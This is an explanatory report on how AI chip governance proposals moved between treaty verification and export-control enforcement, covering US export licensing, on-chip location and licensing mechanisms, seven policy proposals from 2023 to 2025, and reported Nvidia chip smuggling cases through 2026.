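# How AI chip governance turned from treaty verification to export-control enforcement

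## AI chips, export controls and two uses of chip verification

AI chip governance is the attempt to steer the development of artificial intelligence through the processors it runs on. AI chips are data-centre processors, such as Nvidia's H100, that companies use to train and run large AI models. Governments have acted on these chips mostly by restricting who may buy them, and since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful ones to China. Researchers and some legislators also propose functions in the chip, its firmware or its server that would let an outsider find out where the chip is, whether it has permission to run, or what it has computed. Much of the early writing on such functions envisaged using them to verify agreements between states, as inspections do for arms control treaties. In 2024 and 2025 attention moved to a more immediate problem,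 the smuggling of American chips to China.

### AI chips and the firms that make them

Most AI chips descend from the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed for drawing images. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, date the start of modern deep learning to around 2010–2012, when researchers began to train neural networks on GPUs. The computing power behind notable AI models then doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold in 13 years. Better chips explain only part of this growth, because computing power per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years. Most of it came from developers buying more chips and wiring them together. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible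 AI Development*, give more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what a leading developer trains on. Even so, high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule about them need not affect phones or cars.

Nvidia designs its chips but does not manufacture them. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It needs machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, which only ASML of the Netherlands builds. These machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a competitor would need more than money to enter the market. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU design at over 90%, and TSMC's share of contract manufacturing for the smaller, more advanced chip generations at about 90% in 2020, with Samsung making the rest. These figures date from early 2024 or before,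 and the concentration may not last. By 2023 a Chinese manufacturer was already making a fairly advanced chip for Huawei's phones.

The case for governing AI through chips is that they are easier to control than algorithms and trained models, which are files that nobody can recall once they have spread. A chip can do only one user's work at a time, its holder can exclude everyone else, and officials can count chips and look up their speed. Large AI data centres are also hard to hide. A satellite can spot a 25-megawatt building but not a crate holding one eight-chip server, and its images cannot show whether the building trains AI models or hosts websites.

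### How a US export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces American export controls. Whether a seller of AI chips needs a licence depends first on the destination. Since 19 November 2026 the licence requirement has covered three groups of countries, including China, that the US treats as security concerns. It also covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for buyers that belong to US-headquartered companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

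Licence requirements also depend on the buyer. *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*, a note by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, explains that a seller needs a licence for any customer that has its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. This applies wherever the customer is located, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the requirement by ordering through a European subsidiary, for example. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and persons subject to additional licence requirements.

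Suppose a US company wants to sell servers with Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, to a cloud provider in China. Under BIS's *Part 748*, the regulation on licence applications, only a person in the United States may apply to export goods from the country, and the applicant has to name everyone in the chain:

- the purchaser, who enters into the deal abroad;
- any intermediate consignee, such as a freight forwarder, who takes possession of the goods on the way;
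- the ultimate consignee, who receives them;
- the end-user, who actually uses them.

The same company can be the purchaser, ultimate consignee and end-user. A forwarding agent cannot be the ultimate consignee or end-user, a rule meant to prevent an application from naming a middleman as the final recipient. For computers that need a licence for mainland China, the exporter must normally also obtain an end-user statement before shipping them.

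BIS then reviews the application with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described this procedure in *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* in December 2024. BIS has 90 days to decide or refer the matter to the president. Departments that disagree can take the dispute through several interagency bodies and finally to the president. For advanced chips bound for China, BIS applied a "presumption of denial", which meant it refused an application unless the applicant provided enough evidence to justify approval.

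An application to export the H200 servers would now get a somewhat more favorable review. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced conditional case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the H200's level exported from the US to China and Macau. The exporter must certify, among other things, that the sale will not delay orders from American customers and that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what US customers have received. The buyer must screen its own customers. An independent US laboratory must review each shipment before export, usually by testing a sample, to confirm that the chips perform as the application claims.

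Almost all of this is paperwork, and the one physical test measures how fast the chips are, not where they go. The licence holder must tell BIS about any material change, but it can only report changes it knows about. If the cloud provider resells the servers six months later without telling the licence holder, BIS's records will still place them in the first building. If the first sale needs no licence, there isn't even an application to check against. Diversion is moving a lawfully exported chip to a place or buyer that the rules forbid, and smuggling is a deliberate scheme to do so.

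A Chinese company can also use a chip without moving it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes remote access as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting it. BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because nothing passes to the customer. The rule of November 2026 now requires a licence for chips going to a data centre anywhere that gives a company with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese parent more than 12 million units of BIS's measure of processing performance, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The January rule opened case-by-case review to chips rated below 21,000 units each, so the threshold corresponds to more than 570 chips of that class. The control can also reach chips already in place if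 the data centre later takes on such a customer. A location check would not detect that change, because the chip would still be where its owner says it is.

### Where the chip is, whether it may run, what it computed

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in a chip, its firmware or its server that helps check or enforce a rule about the chip. It does not always need new silicon. O'Gara and colleagues count firmware and driver updates that build on chips' existing security features, and they also include network cards and switches. The proposals differ mainly in the question they are meant to answer.

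Location verification checks where a chip is, or at least whether it is outside the forbidden countries. In the ping-based version, a server at a known location sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, the reply time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

Under offline licensing, a chip stops or slows down unless it holds a valid signed licence. An issuer can deliver the licence without a network connection, and it expires after a set amount of computing. This digital licence is separate from the export licence, although a government could make one depend on the other.

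Workload verification checks what a chip, or a cluster of chips, has computed. In the simplest version, the chip keeps a signed count of its own operations. More ambitious versions would distinguish AI training from other work, or let a developer show an inspector that it trained a model on certain data or ran certain safety tests, without handing over the model or the data.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) treats these as separate research problems. It places chip location and workloads under verification, meaning the ability to check a claim, and the enforcement of restrictions on use under security. Offline licensing belongs with enforcement because the chip can stop without an outsider learning anything. The designs all depend on secrets and counters that the owner cannot access. An owner who can read the private key out of a chip can load it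 into another machine, leave that machine in an approved country to answer the challenges, and take the real chip elsewhere.

### Two uses for the same hardware

In a compute agreement, states agree to limit or set conditions on the computing they use for AI. Two governments might, for instance, promise not to train models above a certain size without safety tests. Each would then worry that the other was training in secret and that keeping its own promise would leave it behind. Sastry and colleagues note that arms control treaties have often depended on each side being able to show that it complies. In export-control enforcement, by contrast, one government sets a rule and tries to find out who is breaking it.

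| | Compute agreement | Export-control enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Each party to the agreement, or an inspectorate that all of them trust | One government, perhaps with the chip maker's help |
| Whom they check | Lawful owners, including states, who may cheat in how they use their chips | Buyers, resellers and data centres that may pass chips on, and whoever holds the chips afterwards |
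| What the evidence must prove | What the large clusters computed, and that nobody has left a large cluster out of the declaration | That a particular chip has not gone to a forbidden place or buyer |
| Who must accept it | Both sides, each suspicious of the other's engineers | The enforcing government, and a court if it prosecutes |
| How much evasion is tolerable | Very little | A fair amount, if smuggling becomes slower and dearer |

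The last row of the table shows the biggest difference between the two uses. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations and clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster at that threshold, running at full speed, would perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or just under twelve days. Real training runs reach only part of a cluster's top speed, so they would take longer. Under an agreement with a similar limit, one undeclared site of this kind could complete a prohibited training run within weeks, even if every other site complied. For export controls, a check that stops only half of all diverted chips still cuts diversion by half.

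The two uses also differ in how they can handle an unclear result. A chip's reply can come late because the chip is far away or because the network is busy. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume a chip is in a forbidden location when a measurement cannot rule it out. That could work for BIS, which can ask the owner for further proof or hold back the next shipment. Between rival states, the same rule would lead one state to accuse the other of a violation whenever a slow connection made a chip's location unclear.

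How secure a mechanism must be also depends on how hard the chip's owner will try to defeat it. O'Gara and colleagues borrow a scale from earlier work with three levels: owners who spend little on an attack and badly want to avoid discovery, owners who spend heavily but still hide it, and owners who spend heavily and do not care who knows. A commercial data centre in a third country that hopes to buy more chips next year probably sits near the bottom. A state that cheats on an agreement would sit in the middle, because it has a large budget but wants to avoid discovery. O'Gara and colleagues write that an agreement requires mechanisms "that cannot be evaded by either side", a far higher standard than catching a careless reseller. Smuggling complicates this, because once a chip is in China its new owner may have little to lose by taking it apart. But the enforcer still learns something when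 a chip stops responding, even if nobody can say where it went.

The same mechanism can serve both uses. O'Gara and colleagues present location verification as support for export controls, but add that it could eventually support international agreements about who gets advanced hardware. They also think that good enough monitoring could reduce the need for export controls, and that Nvidia could use it to stop customers from breaking its terms of service by filling data centres with cheaper gaming chips. An author who supports one of these mechanisms can therefore argue for it on different grounds without changing the design.

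### Did the field change direction?

That makes the shift in focus from treaties to smuggling harder to establish than to assert. How far did the purpose of these mechanisms change, why did it change, and did that affect which mechanism people chose to build? Evidence of smuggling may have persuaded people who had been thinking about treaties. Or they may have had both aims all along and put forward the one that Congress would listen to. The purpose may also have had little effect on the choice of mechanism, and location verification may have pulled ahead because it was the nearest to being ready.

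Different kinds of evidence help explain different parts of this history. The proposals show which purpose their writers stated and when, although anyone seeking a hearing in Washington has a reason to lead with its current worries. Smuggling cases show that chips were diverted and by what routes, but not how many, because the evidence comes mostly from schemes that were uncovered. Estimates of the total depend on assumptions about chips that nobody saw. If writers and legislators began to focus on smuggling only after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the release may have prompted them; if they began earlier, it can at most have sped them up. Laws and bills show what officials were prepared to impose on companies, which often differs from what researchers recommended, but they seldom record why the drafters preferred one mechanism to another. Engineering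 tests can show which mechanisms would have worked on the chips of the time, and so whether the people choosing between them had much choice, but not what their motives were.

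## What the proposals said they were for, 2023 to 2026

Seven chip governance proposals from 2023 to 2025 only loosely fit a shift from treaty verification to export-control enforcement in 2024 and 2025. If they fit it closely, the early ones would be about how governments could check on each other, and the later ones about how to keep American chips out of China. But two put export controls first as early as January 2024, and one from May 2025 is mostly about checking how companies train AI models.

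### Inspectors for AI training

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) comes closest to a pure verification proposal. (Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model.) Shavit asks how a government could find out whether the training of a large model had broken agreed rules, such as a limit on computing power or a ban on certain training data. The developer could be a domestic company, or a foreign company or state that had joined an agreement. For the foreign case, he draws on nuclear arms control. Under the START treaties, for example, Russia let Americans inspect its missiles at random because it wanted to be sure the United States was keeping to the same limits.

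Shavit assumes an opponent that will cheat only if it can still look compliant, but that may use government hackers to do so. In his scheme, chips save occasional snapshots of the model in training, inspectors compare a sample of these with the owner's records, and chip-producing countries track where every chip goes. Smuggling would therefore be a problem for a treaty too. An owner who secretly acquired 10,000 chips could declare all its others, pass every inspection, and train the forbidden model on the undeclared ones. Shavit admits that hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use and that governments might be unable to find many of them, so his scheme could catch only training runs too large to run on the untracked chips.

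He also discusses the US export controls of October 2022, which he thinks verification might replace. If the US and China agreed on permitted uses for the restricted chips, and the US could check that Chinese companies kept to them, the US might be able to lift some restrictions or avoid new ones. A Chinese company would then buy its chips openly and accept inspections. So even the proposal closest to arms control addressed export controls, and about half of it concerned ordinary domestic regulation.

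### Export controls first, in January 2024

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips* on 8 January 2024. The report proposes "on-chip governance mechanisms". It presents export-control enforcement as their promising near-term use, and international agreements and other rules on large training runs as later uses.

The argument for starting with export controls is partly commercial. To work, the controls have to cover many countries, because a chip sold to an uncontrolled country can end up in a controlled one. But broad controls cost American firms sales and give foreign buyers a reason to look for chips without American parts. CNAS thought that if chips could enforce conditions, BIS could aim its rules at particular users and uses instead of whole countries. The report describes smuggling as one reason chips get past broad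 controls, already happening and likely to grow, and cites a study of it that Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald had written for CNAS the previous October.

At the centre of the design is a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. It would block the chip from running without up-to-date firmware and, where the rules require one, a current operating licence. CNAS proposed to introduce this in stages:

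- Firmware updates would first add a simple licence, tied to the export licence, to chips bound for countries with a high risk of diversion.
- Later hardware would show visible damage if anyone opened it, which is enough where inspectors can visit now and then.
- Further generations would resist tampering well enough to make most visits unnecessary.

The report estimates that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate hardware security. It distinguishes between settings where the chip's owner is minimally, covertly or openly adversarial, and warns that commercial security features are not designed to stop a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip.

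Most of the recommendations are for the US government. The White House would set up a working group under the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the Commerce Department would promise chip designers access to export markets if they built in the features. One suggested reward was to relax the presumption of denial for lower-risk customers in China, which would have led to more legal exports there, under supervision.

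Ten days later the research organisation RAND published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), by Kulp, Gonzales, Smith and colleagues. Its subtitle describes technical ways to "exempt" products from export-control categories 3A090 and 4A090, under which BIS controls advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them. Kulp and colleagues start from export-control objectives, so the paper is hard to read as a treaty proposal. They then work through the threats a mechanism would face, the ways to attack it and the protections available.

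The word "exempt" in the subtitle, though, refers to letting a chip out of the restricted category if it carries the right safeguards, which is a different aim from catching chips that have evaded the controls. The paper's two mechanisms, offline licensing and the "fixed set", suit the aim of exemption. In a fixed set, a chip can exchange data at high speed only with a group of chips chosen in advance. Someone who bought a hundred sets of eight could use each set for modest work, but could not wire all 800 chips together to train a large model. Both mechanisms limit what the holder can do with a chip, but neither would let BIS detect that the chip had moved from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen.

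A BIS rule of October 2023 is the most likely reason that two reports on the same idea, both about export controls, appeared within ten days of each other. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS justified its restrictions by citing China's plans to use AI models to overtake the United States militarily. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department had also requested public comments in a way that signalled interest in on-chip governance. RAND's subtitle reads like a response to such a request. If it was one, the regulator's request influenced how researchers described their work more than a year before DeepSeek's R1 and before most of the publicity about smuggling.

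At least one outside reader gave little weight to the export-control framing. A security blogger who writes as struct (2024) discussed the RAND and CNAS papers together that April as similar schemes for monitoring chips and enforcing rules on them while they train large models. The blogger compared the schemes to digital rights management, the locks that stop customers from copying films and games.

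### A broad survey and a narrow tool

Sastry and colleagues published their survey of compute governance in February 2024. Lennart Heim, one of the lead authors, had also worked on the RAND paper a month earlier, but the two texts are very different. Sastry and colleagues list twelve illustrative policies without recommending any particular one. These include an international chip registry, privacy-preserving monitoring of workloads, limits on networking between chips, and a requirement that several parties approve a risky training run. They use "policymaker" for anyone with legitimate authority to change the rules, including AI companies and coalitions of governments. An appendix compares computing power with uranium. The summary lists diversion as a risk of compute governance, along with evasion and the danger that countries will build separate supply chains.

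The RAND paper and the survey probably differ on the purpose of chip governance because the paper addressed a question about US export rules and the survey addressed a general one. Heim is unlikely to have changed his mind between 18 January and 14 February.

Of the seven proposals, *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and published in May 2024, was the first whose main purpose was finding diverted chips. Because regulators have no reliable way to know where exported chips end up, it recommends ping-based checks and a central register of chips. A regulator could use the results to decide which data centres to investigate, and chip companies could try the method voluntarily on the chips most likely to be diverted. Onni Aarne had also worked on the CNAS report, so he too moved from a general platform to a specific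 tool within months. Brass and Aarne make the same commercial argument as that report, hoping that better tracking would reduce the need for country-wide bans or licence requirements.

By December 2024 CNAS had returned to the subject with a working paper, *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), by Fist, Burga and Chilukuri. They argued that export controls are costly, but that without them the United States might need intrusive surveillance to stop hostile states and groups from misusing AI. They thought hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are checks built into data-centre hardware, could offer a better trade-off.

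### Two proposals from 2025

O'Gara and colleagues' report of May 2025 came out of a workshop the previous August with researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. Gabriel Kulp, who led the RAND paper on export-control exemptions, was one of its main authors. If the field as a whole had moved from treaties to export controls, one would expect his work to have become more focused on exports in those sixteen months. It became less so. In their summary, O'Gara and colleagues describe four mechanisms and give each its own purpose:

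- Verifiable training and inference, a form of workload verification, would strengthen outside oversight of developers. Auditors could even evaluate a model without seeing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.
- Verifiable cluster configuration would show which chips work together in a training run, and could cap their number if the risks and the law justified it.
- Location verification would let honest owners show cheaply that they still have their chips.
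- Offline licensing would enforce safety rules in a future where governments license the use of AI chips, and would give countries confidence that others were complying.

Location verification is the only mechanism included mainly for export controls. Offline licensing, which RAND had examined as a way to exempt chips from export controls, is now meant to support safety standards and international cooperation. The workshop's participants also considered opponents stronger than a reseller, including states. O'Gara and colleagues presented the work in July 2025 in a ten-minute talk at a technical AI governance workshop at ICML, a machine-learning conference, where the audience was more likely to build such mechanisms than to regulate them.

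Burga (2025) wrote *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* for BIS. Tao Burga, of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, also co-wrote the CNAS working paper. He was concerned about a gap in the rules of early 2025. In many countries, a single firm could receive 1,700 H100s a year, or other chips with the same total computing power, without an export licence, and there was no limit for the country as a whole. He put the price of 1,700 H100s at $42.5 million, or about $25,000 each. A smuggler could register a shell company online within days for a few thousand dollars.

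He proposed to cut the allowance from 1,700 chips to 200 in countries with a higher risk of diversion, such as Malaysia, Singapore and India. Chips with approved security features would keep the old limit. To collect 17,000 uncertified chips, a smuggler would then need 85 shell companies instead of ten. The main difficulty would be inventing 85 believable customers, any one of which might attract attention. The extra registration fees, perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars, would be trivial next to $425 million worth of chips. The smuggler could still use ten companies to buy certified chips, but those chips could report a change in location.

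Under Burga's draft text for the rule, a feature that lets BIS regularly check that chips have not gone to a forbidden destination could earn certification 60 days after publication. A feature that sharply reduces a chip's usefulness for forbidden purposes, for example by withdrawing its operating licence, could earn it after ten months. Location checks came first because he believed existing chips could already support ping-based location verification, while other features needed more research. For the same reason, he thought the government could reasonably require location checks on all exported chips, but not features that did not yet work commercially.

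He also ruled out selling secured chips to China or Russia, because a determined state might defeat the safeguards. The year before, CNAS had been willing to consider easier licences for some Chinese customers.

### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Stated purpose | Intended user | Assumed adversary | Preferred mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit, 2023 | Enforce rules on large training runs, at home and between states | Governments and international inspectors | A cheat who must look compliant, possibly with state hackers | Logs of training on the chip, inspections and chip tracking |
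| CNAS, January 2024 | Export-control enforcement first, international agreements later | US agencies, then allies | Three levels, from minimal to open | Security module with operating licences and attestation |
| Kulp and colleagues (RAND), January 2024 | Meet export-control goals, with exemptions for safeguarded chips | US government | Anyone who tries to break the safeguards | Offline licensing and fixed sets |
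| Sastry and colleagues, February 2024 | Visibility, allocation and enforcement in AI policy generally | Any legitimate authority | Reckless or malicious developers | None; twelve illustrations |
| Brass and Aarne (IAPS), May 2024 | Deter and catch smuggling | Regulators, with help from chip designers | Smugglers who may fake a location | Ping-based location verification |
| O'Gara and colleagues, May 2025 | Verify responsible AI development; support export controls and agreements | Governments, auditors and developers | Skilled attackers, up to states | None; four candidates |
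| Burga, 2025 | Reduce smuggling without blanket bans | BIS | Smugglers who use shell companies | Location verification first, licensing and limits on use later |

Only Shavit's proposal treats agreements between states as a main purpose and export controls as a minor one. Its other main purpose is domestic regulation. Four other proposals put export controls first, and three of them date from the first five months of 2024. The remaining two state their purpose in general terms, one from before the supposed pivot and one from the middle of it. If the table shows a change of purpose at all, the change happened between Shavit's paper and January 2024, too early for the events of 2025 to explain it.

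Seven texts are a small sample, and they are not independent, since Heim, Kulp, Aarne and Burga each worked on more than one proposal of the period. Three of the four that put export controls first also come from institutions that write for US policymakers. A list of academic papers would look different. Shavit mentions related work by Baker on the lessons of nuclear arms control for verifying AI agreements. Adding it would make the 2023 proposals look more focused on treaties, but the January 2024 proposals would still include export controls.

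Work on treaties also continued into 2026. *Verification for International AI Governance*, which Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published in July 2025, covers hardware-enabled mechanisms together with human inspectors, cryptography and controls on personnel. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) rates the feasibility of 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale, from deployable now to speculative, and its subtitle names both regulatory compliance and treaty verification. Ansari criticizes policy proposals for repeatedly invoking such mechanisms although engineers have hardly examined them.

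One purpose did not replace the other. The bigger change was within the export-control proposals. In January 2024 CNAS and RAND were interested in safeguards that would make chips safer to sell, so that the United States could restrict sales less. Brass and Aarne, and then Burga, gave more weight to finding chips that had already gone where they should not have. Both proposals kept the hope of freer trade, but by 2025 Burga offered it only to allies and neutral countries. When BIS reopened some sales to China in 2026, it relied mainly on volume limits, certificates and a laboratory test of performance.

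The change of emphasis also brought the proposals closer to something an agency could adopt. CNAS wanted a working group and a research programme. Burga offered paragraphs for BIS to insert into a named regulation. Treaty proposals could not easily make the same progress, because no government was negotiating a compute agreement that needed a draft annex on chips. The apparent turn towards smuggling may partly reflect the fact that there were officials to whom export-control proposals could be sent.

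### What a funder asked for

Funding might have pushed researchers in the same direction. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on threats from AI, pandemics and nuclear weapons, offered between $2 million and $10 million for technical work through its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, which was open until 6 June 2025. It asked applicants to show how their mechanism would help enforce export controls, protect model weights from theft, or verify international agreements on AI.

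Longview Philanthropy's call covered prototypes, tamper-resistant enclosures for Nvidia chips, attempts to break existing and new security features, and workshops. Longview gave priority to four kinds of prototype. Location verification was listed first and described in the most detail. Longview wanted a ping-based system that worked with leading Nvidia chips, was accurate to within about 100 to 500 kilometres and could run across many data centres. Offline licensing came second. The other two were devices that would slow the theft of a model by limiting how fast data can leave a machine, and sensors that infer what kind of work a chip is doing from its power use or heat. Longview was also open to other ways for owners to prove what their chips had computed, but gave them lower priority.

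Longview Philanthropy's selection criteria suggest that location verification ranked high because it could be deployed soon, not necessarily because funders were responding to smuggling. Longview expected AI to advance quickly, so it wanted mechanisms that developers could put into use within one to five years, preferably through firmware or add-on parts. Location verification already had an initial prototype, and a recent US export rule had mentioned ping times as a way for data-centre operators to show compliance. Even a funder who cared only about treaties would have scored it well under these criteria.

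At the larger end of the scale, the call included possible seed funding for a new organisation to build FlexHEG, an ambitious secure processor that could enforce many different rules on a chip. The grant would be $2 million to $10 million, the same range as for the whole call, and the work would take many person-years. That is a large bet on a device whose main attraction is its flexibility, and BIS would not need such a device to find a missing server.

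Longview Philanthropy also had in mind an opponent closer to Shavit's than to Burga's. It thought that ordinary companies could be kept honest without special hardware, and that nobody could stop a state that openly attacked its chips. It thought the hardware would be useful between these extremes, against owners who want to cheat but fear discovery. That description fits a party to an agreement better than a buyer in China who already has smuggled chips.

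The call shows that by 2025 a donor adviser concerned with catastrophic risk considered export-control enforcement worth funding. But it is a single call from a single funder, and without a comparison with earlier grants it cannot show that money moved from one purpose to the other.

### Stated reasons and real ones

A researcher worried mostly about an AI arms race might still write about smuggling, because a congressional staffer could act on it that same year. The proposals contain a few hints of this motive but no explicit statement of it.

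*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design*, a technical paper on offline licensing from April 2024, has export controls in its title. But its abstract opens with a different use, preventing the unregulated training of potentially dangerous AI models, and the licences come from an unnamed "regulator". A reader at BIS and a reader worried about runaway AI could each find their own concern within a few lines. The title may have been chosen with Washington in mind, or it may reflect a belief that export controls were the first place anyone would use the idea.

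Other researchers explicitly propose building tools before anyone has settled how to use them. O'Gara and colleagues argue that researchers cannot foresee which policies will turn out to be desirable, and should therefore give governments "optionality", a set of mechanisms to use or leave alone. CNAS made a similar case for putting security features into chips early, so that governments could leave them unused until a new danger required them. Both reports list several possible uses openly, and CNAS included international agreements in its summary, which counts against reading the proposals as a plan to get the hardware installed for one reason and use it for another.

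Longview's advertising for its call is better evidence that export controls were not just a pretext. *Funding Round on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, its announcement, was posted on LessWrong, an online forum where many readers worry about AI catastrophe and would have needed little persuasion about treaties. The announcement also lists export controls first and agreements last. If Longview had used export controls only to win over Washington, it would have had no reason to put them first for these readers. But much of the text was copied from the official call, which could also explain the order.

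The choice of mechanism may be better evidence of motive than any stated reason. Besides hindering smugglers, CNAS's security module could verify how much computing a training run had used and on which data. That would be useful for a treaty, but also for export rules that depend on how the buyer uses the chip. Location verification is much less useful for a treaty because it cannot show what a chip has computed. If Brass and Aarne mainly wanted to verify treaties, they chose a poor tool, except perhaps as a first step. They suggest that regulators could later lock chips remotely if they turn up in restricted places, once the chips have the necessary mechanisms.

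## Smuggling cases in the press, the courts and trade records

When CNAS and RAND published their proposals in January 2024, there was little public evidence of AI chip smuggling. *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, published by IAPS in October 2023, had concluded that smuggling was already happening "to a limited extent" and might grow. In April 2024 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, listed 11 possible smuggling tactics in *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*. CSIS thought evasion was probably more common than people suspected, but said the specifics were unclear. Most of the known cases became public later, sometimes more than two years after the events. The evidence for them varies in strength, from a vendor's boast to a reporter up to an admission in a plea deal.

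### Press investigations and the Singapore charges

The first large press investigations appeared in the summer of 2024. In July the Wall Street Journal reported that more than 70 distributors were offering restricted Nvidia chips on online marketplaces, and said it had spoken to 25 of them. In August the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell such chips, and spoke to 11 of them. One vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. The research organisation Epoch AI summarises both investigations in *Diversion and resale* (2026), its collection of the public evidence on smuggling.

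Selling these chips is legal inside China, so vendors could advertise and reporters could find them. The reporting shows that a market existed, but vendors' accounts of their own orders are hard to check and seldom explain how the chips entered the country. The American nonprofit C4ADS gave the New York Times firmer evidence. It reviewed more than 100,000 public procurement documents and found that some of the organisations in them were on the US Entity List for supporting China's military modernisation. In trade records, it also found a Vietnamese company that appeared to be importing servers from Taiwan that contained restricted chips.

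One case on Epoch AI's list shows that sellers were already making some checks. A broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 chips for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The order was so large that Nvidia's staff had to inspect the site to make sure the buyer installed the equipment properly. Epoch AI still lists the chips as an alleged diversion, and its list excludes attempts known to have failed.

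According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Singapore charged three men with fraud in early 2025, reportedly because of evidence that chips were going from Singapore to DeepSeek. Two entries on Epoch AI's list, under the names Li Ming and Aperia, probably refer to this case. Together they cover about 15,600 H100s worth $390 million. Fraud charges concern deception, so even a conviction might not establish where the chips ended up.

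### A billion dollars in three months

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its export rules that April. It had examined dozens of sales contracts and company filings and spoken to people with direct knowledge of the deals. Distributors in three Chinese provinces were selling ready-to-use servers for about $489,000 each, around 50% more than similar products cost in the US. That left roughly $163,000 per server for smugglers and middlemen. The most widely available chip was the B200, part of Blackwell, then Nvidia's newest generation. One distributor compared the choice of vendors to a seafood market, according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion worth*.

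The newspaper found no evidence that Nvidia took part in the trade or knew of it. Nvidia replied that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Two months earlier, the AI company Anthropic had warned of smuggling worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and Nvidia had accused it of telling tall tales.

American prosecutors were meanwhile bringing smaller cases. They charged two people who ran ALX Solutions, a company founded shortly after the 2022 export controls. The company sent more than 20 shipments to freight forwarders in Southeast Asia, but its payments came from companies in China and Hong Kong. The Decoder reported in *Two face trial for exporting Nvidia AI chips* that US officials could not find the Singapore company that was supposed to receive a shipment worth $28.4 million.

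In a Florida case, prosecutors alleged that two men used a fake property company in Tampa to send 400 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, to China through Thailand and Malaysia between October 2024 and January 2025. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) reports that law enforcement stopped two further shipments. Another US case, against Hao Global, ended in a plea deal in late 2025. Epoch AI takes from that deal a figure of 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China, which is based on an admission but is small compared with the numbers in press reports.

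### Dummy servers and a seizure at sea

On 19 March 2026 US authorities arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, as Kozlowskyj (2026) recounts in *AI Chip Smuggling*. Prosecutors charged Liaw along with a sales executive in Taiwan and a contractor over the sale of about $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia. They allege that the defendants put substitute servers in place and moved identification labels onto them so that auditors would think the real ones were still there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs could be*.

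The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers sold to the intermediary. Prosecutors allege that most of the servers the intermediary ordered at the defendants' direction went to China, but they specify only $510 million worth, from April and May 2025. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Supermicro is not a defendant.

A few days later, authorities arrested three men over a failed plan. In October 2023 one of them had allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of which contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. The group pretended the buyers were in Thailand. When one partner mentioned China in a draft pitch to potential clients, another allegedly told him to delete every reference to it. A company's compliance checks stopped the order, and a second attempt to buy 500 servers also failed. The case is evidence of intent and of paperwork checks that worked, but it does not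 add to the total number of smuggled chips.

In May 2026 Taiwan's Coast Guard seized 56 servers leaving the island. In August prosecutors charged nine people and alleged that they had already smuggled 74 other servers to China after declaring Japan as the destination. The servers contained B300 chips, a newer Blackwell model. Company staff had to visit any customer buying more than eight such servers, according to PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China*.

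One of the nine is an Nvidia manager. Prosecutors say he helped win the company's approval for the sale of all 130 servers to a local firm that had neither the space nor the money for them, and hid that a Chinese entity was paying. Nvidia disputes this and says it found no sign that he knew of the scheme. Taiwan had not yet aligned its export rules with Washington's, so prosecutors charged him with forgery and breach of trust instead, as NDTV Profit reported in *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case*.

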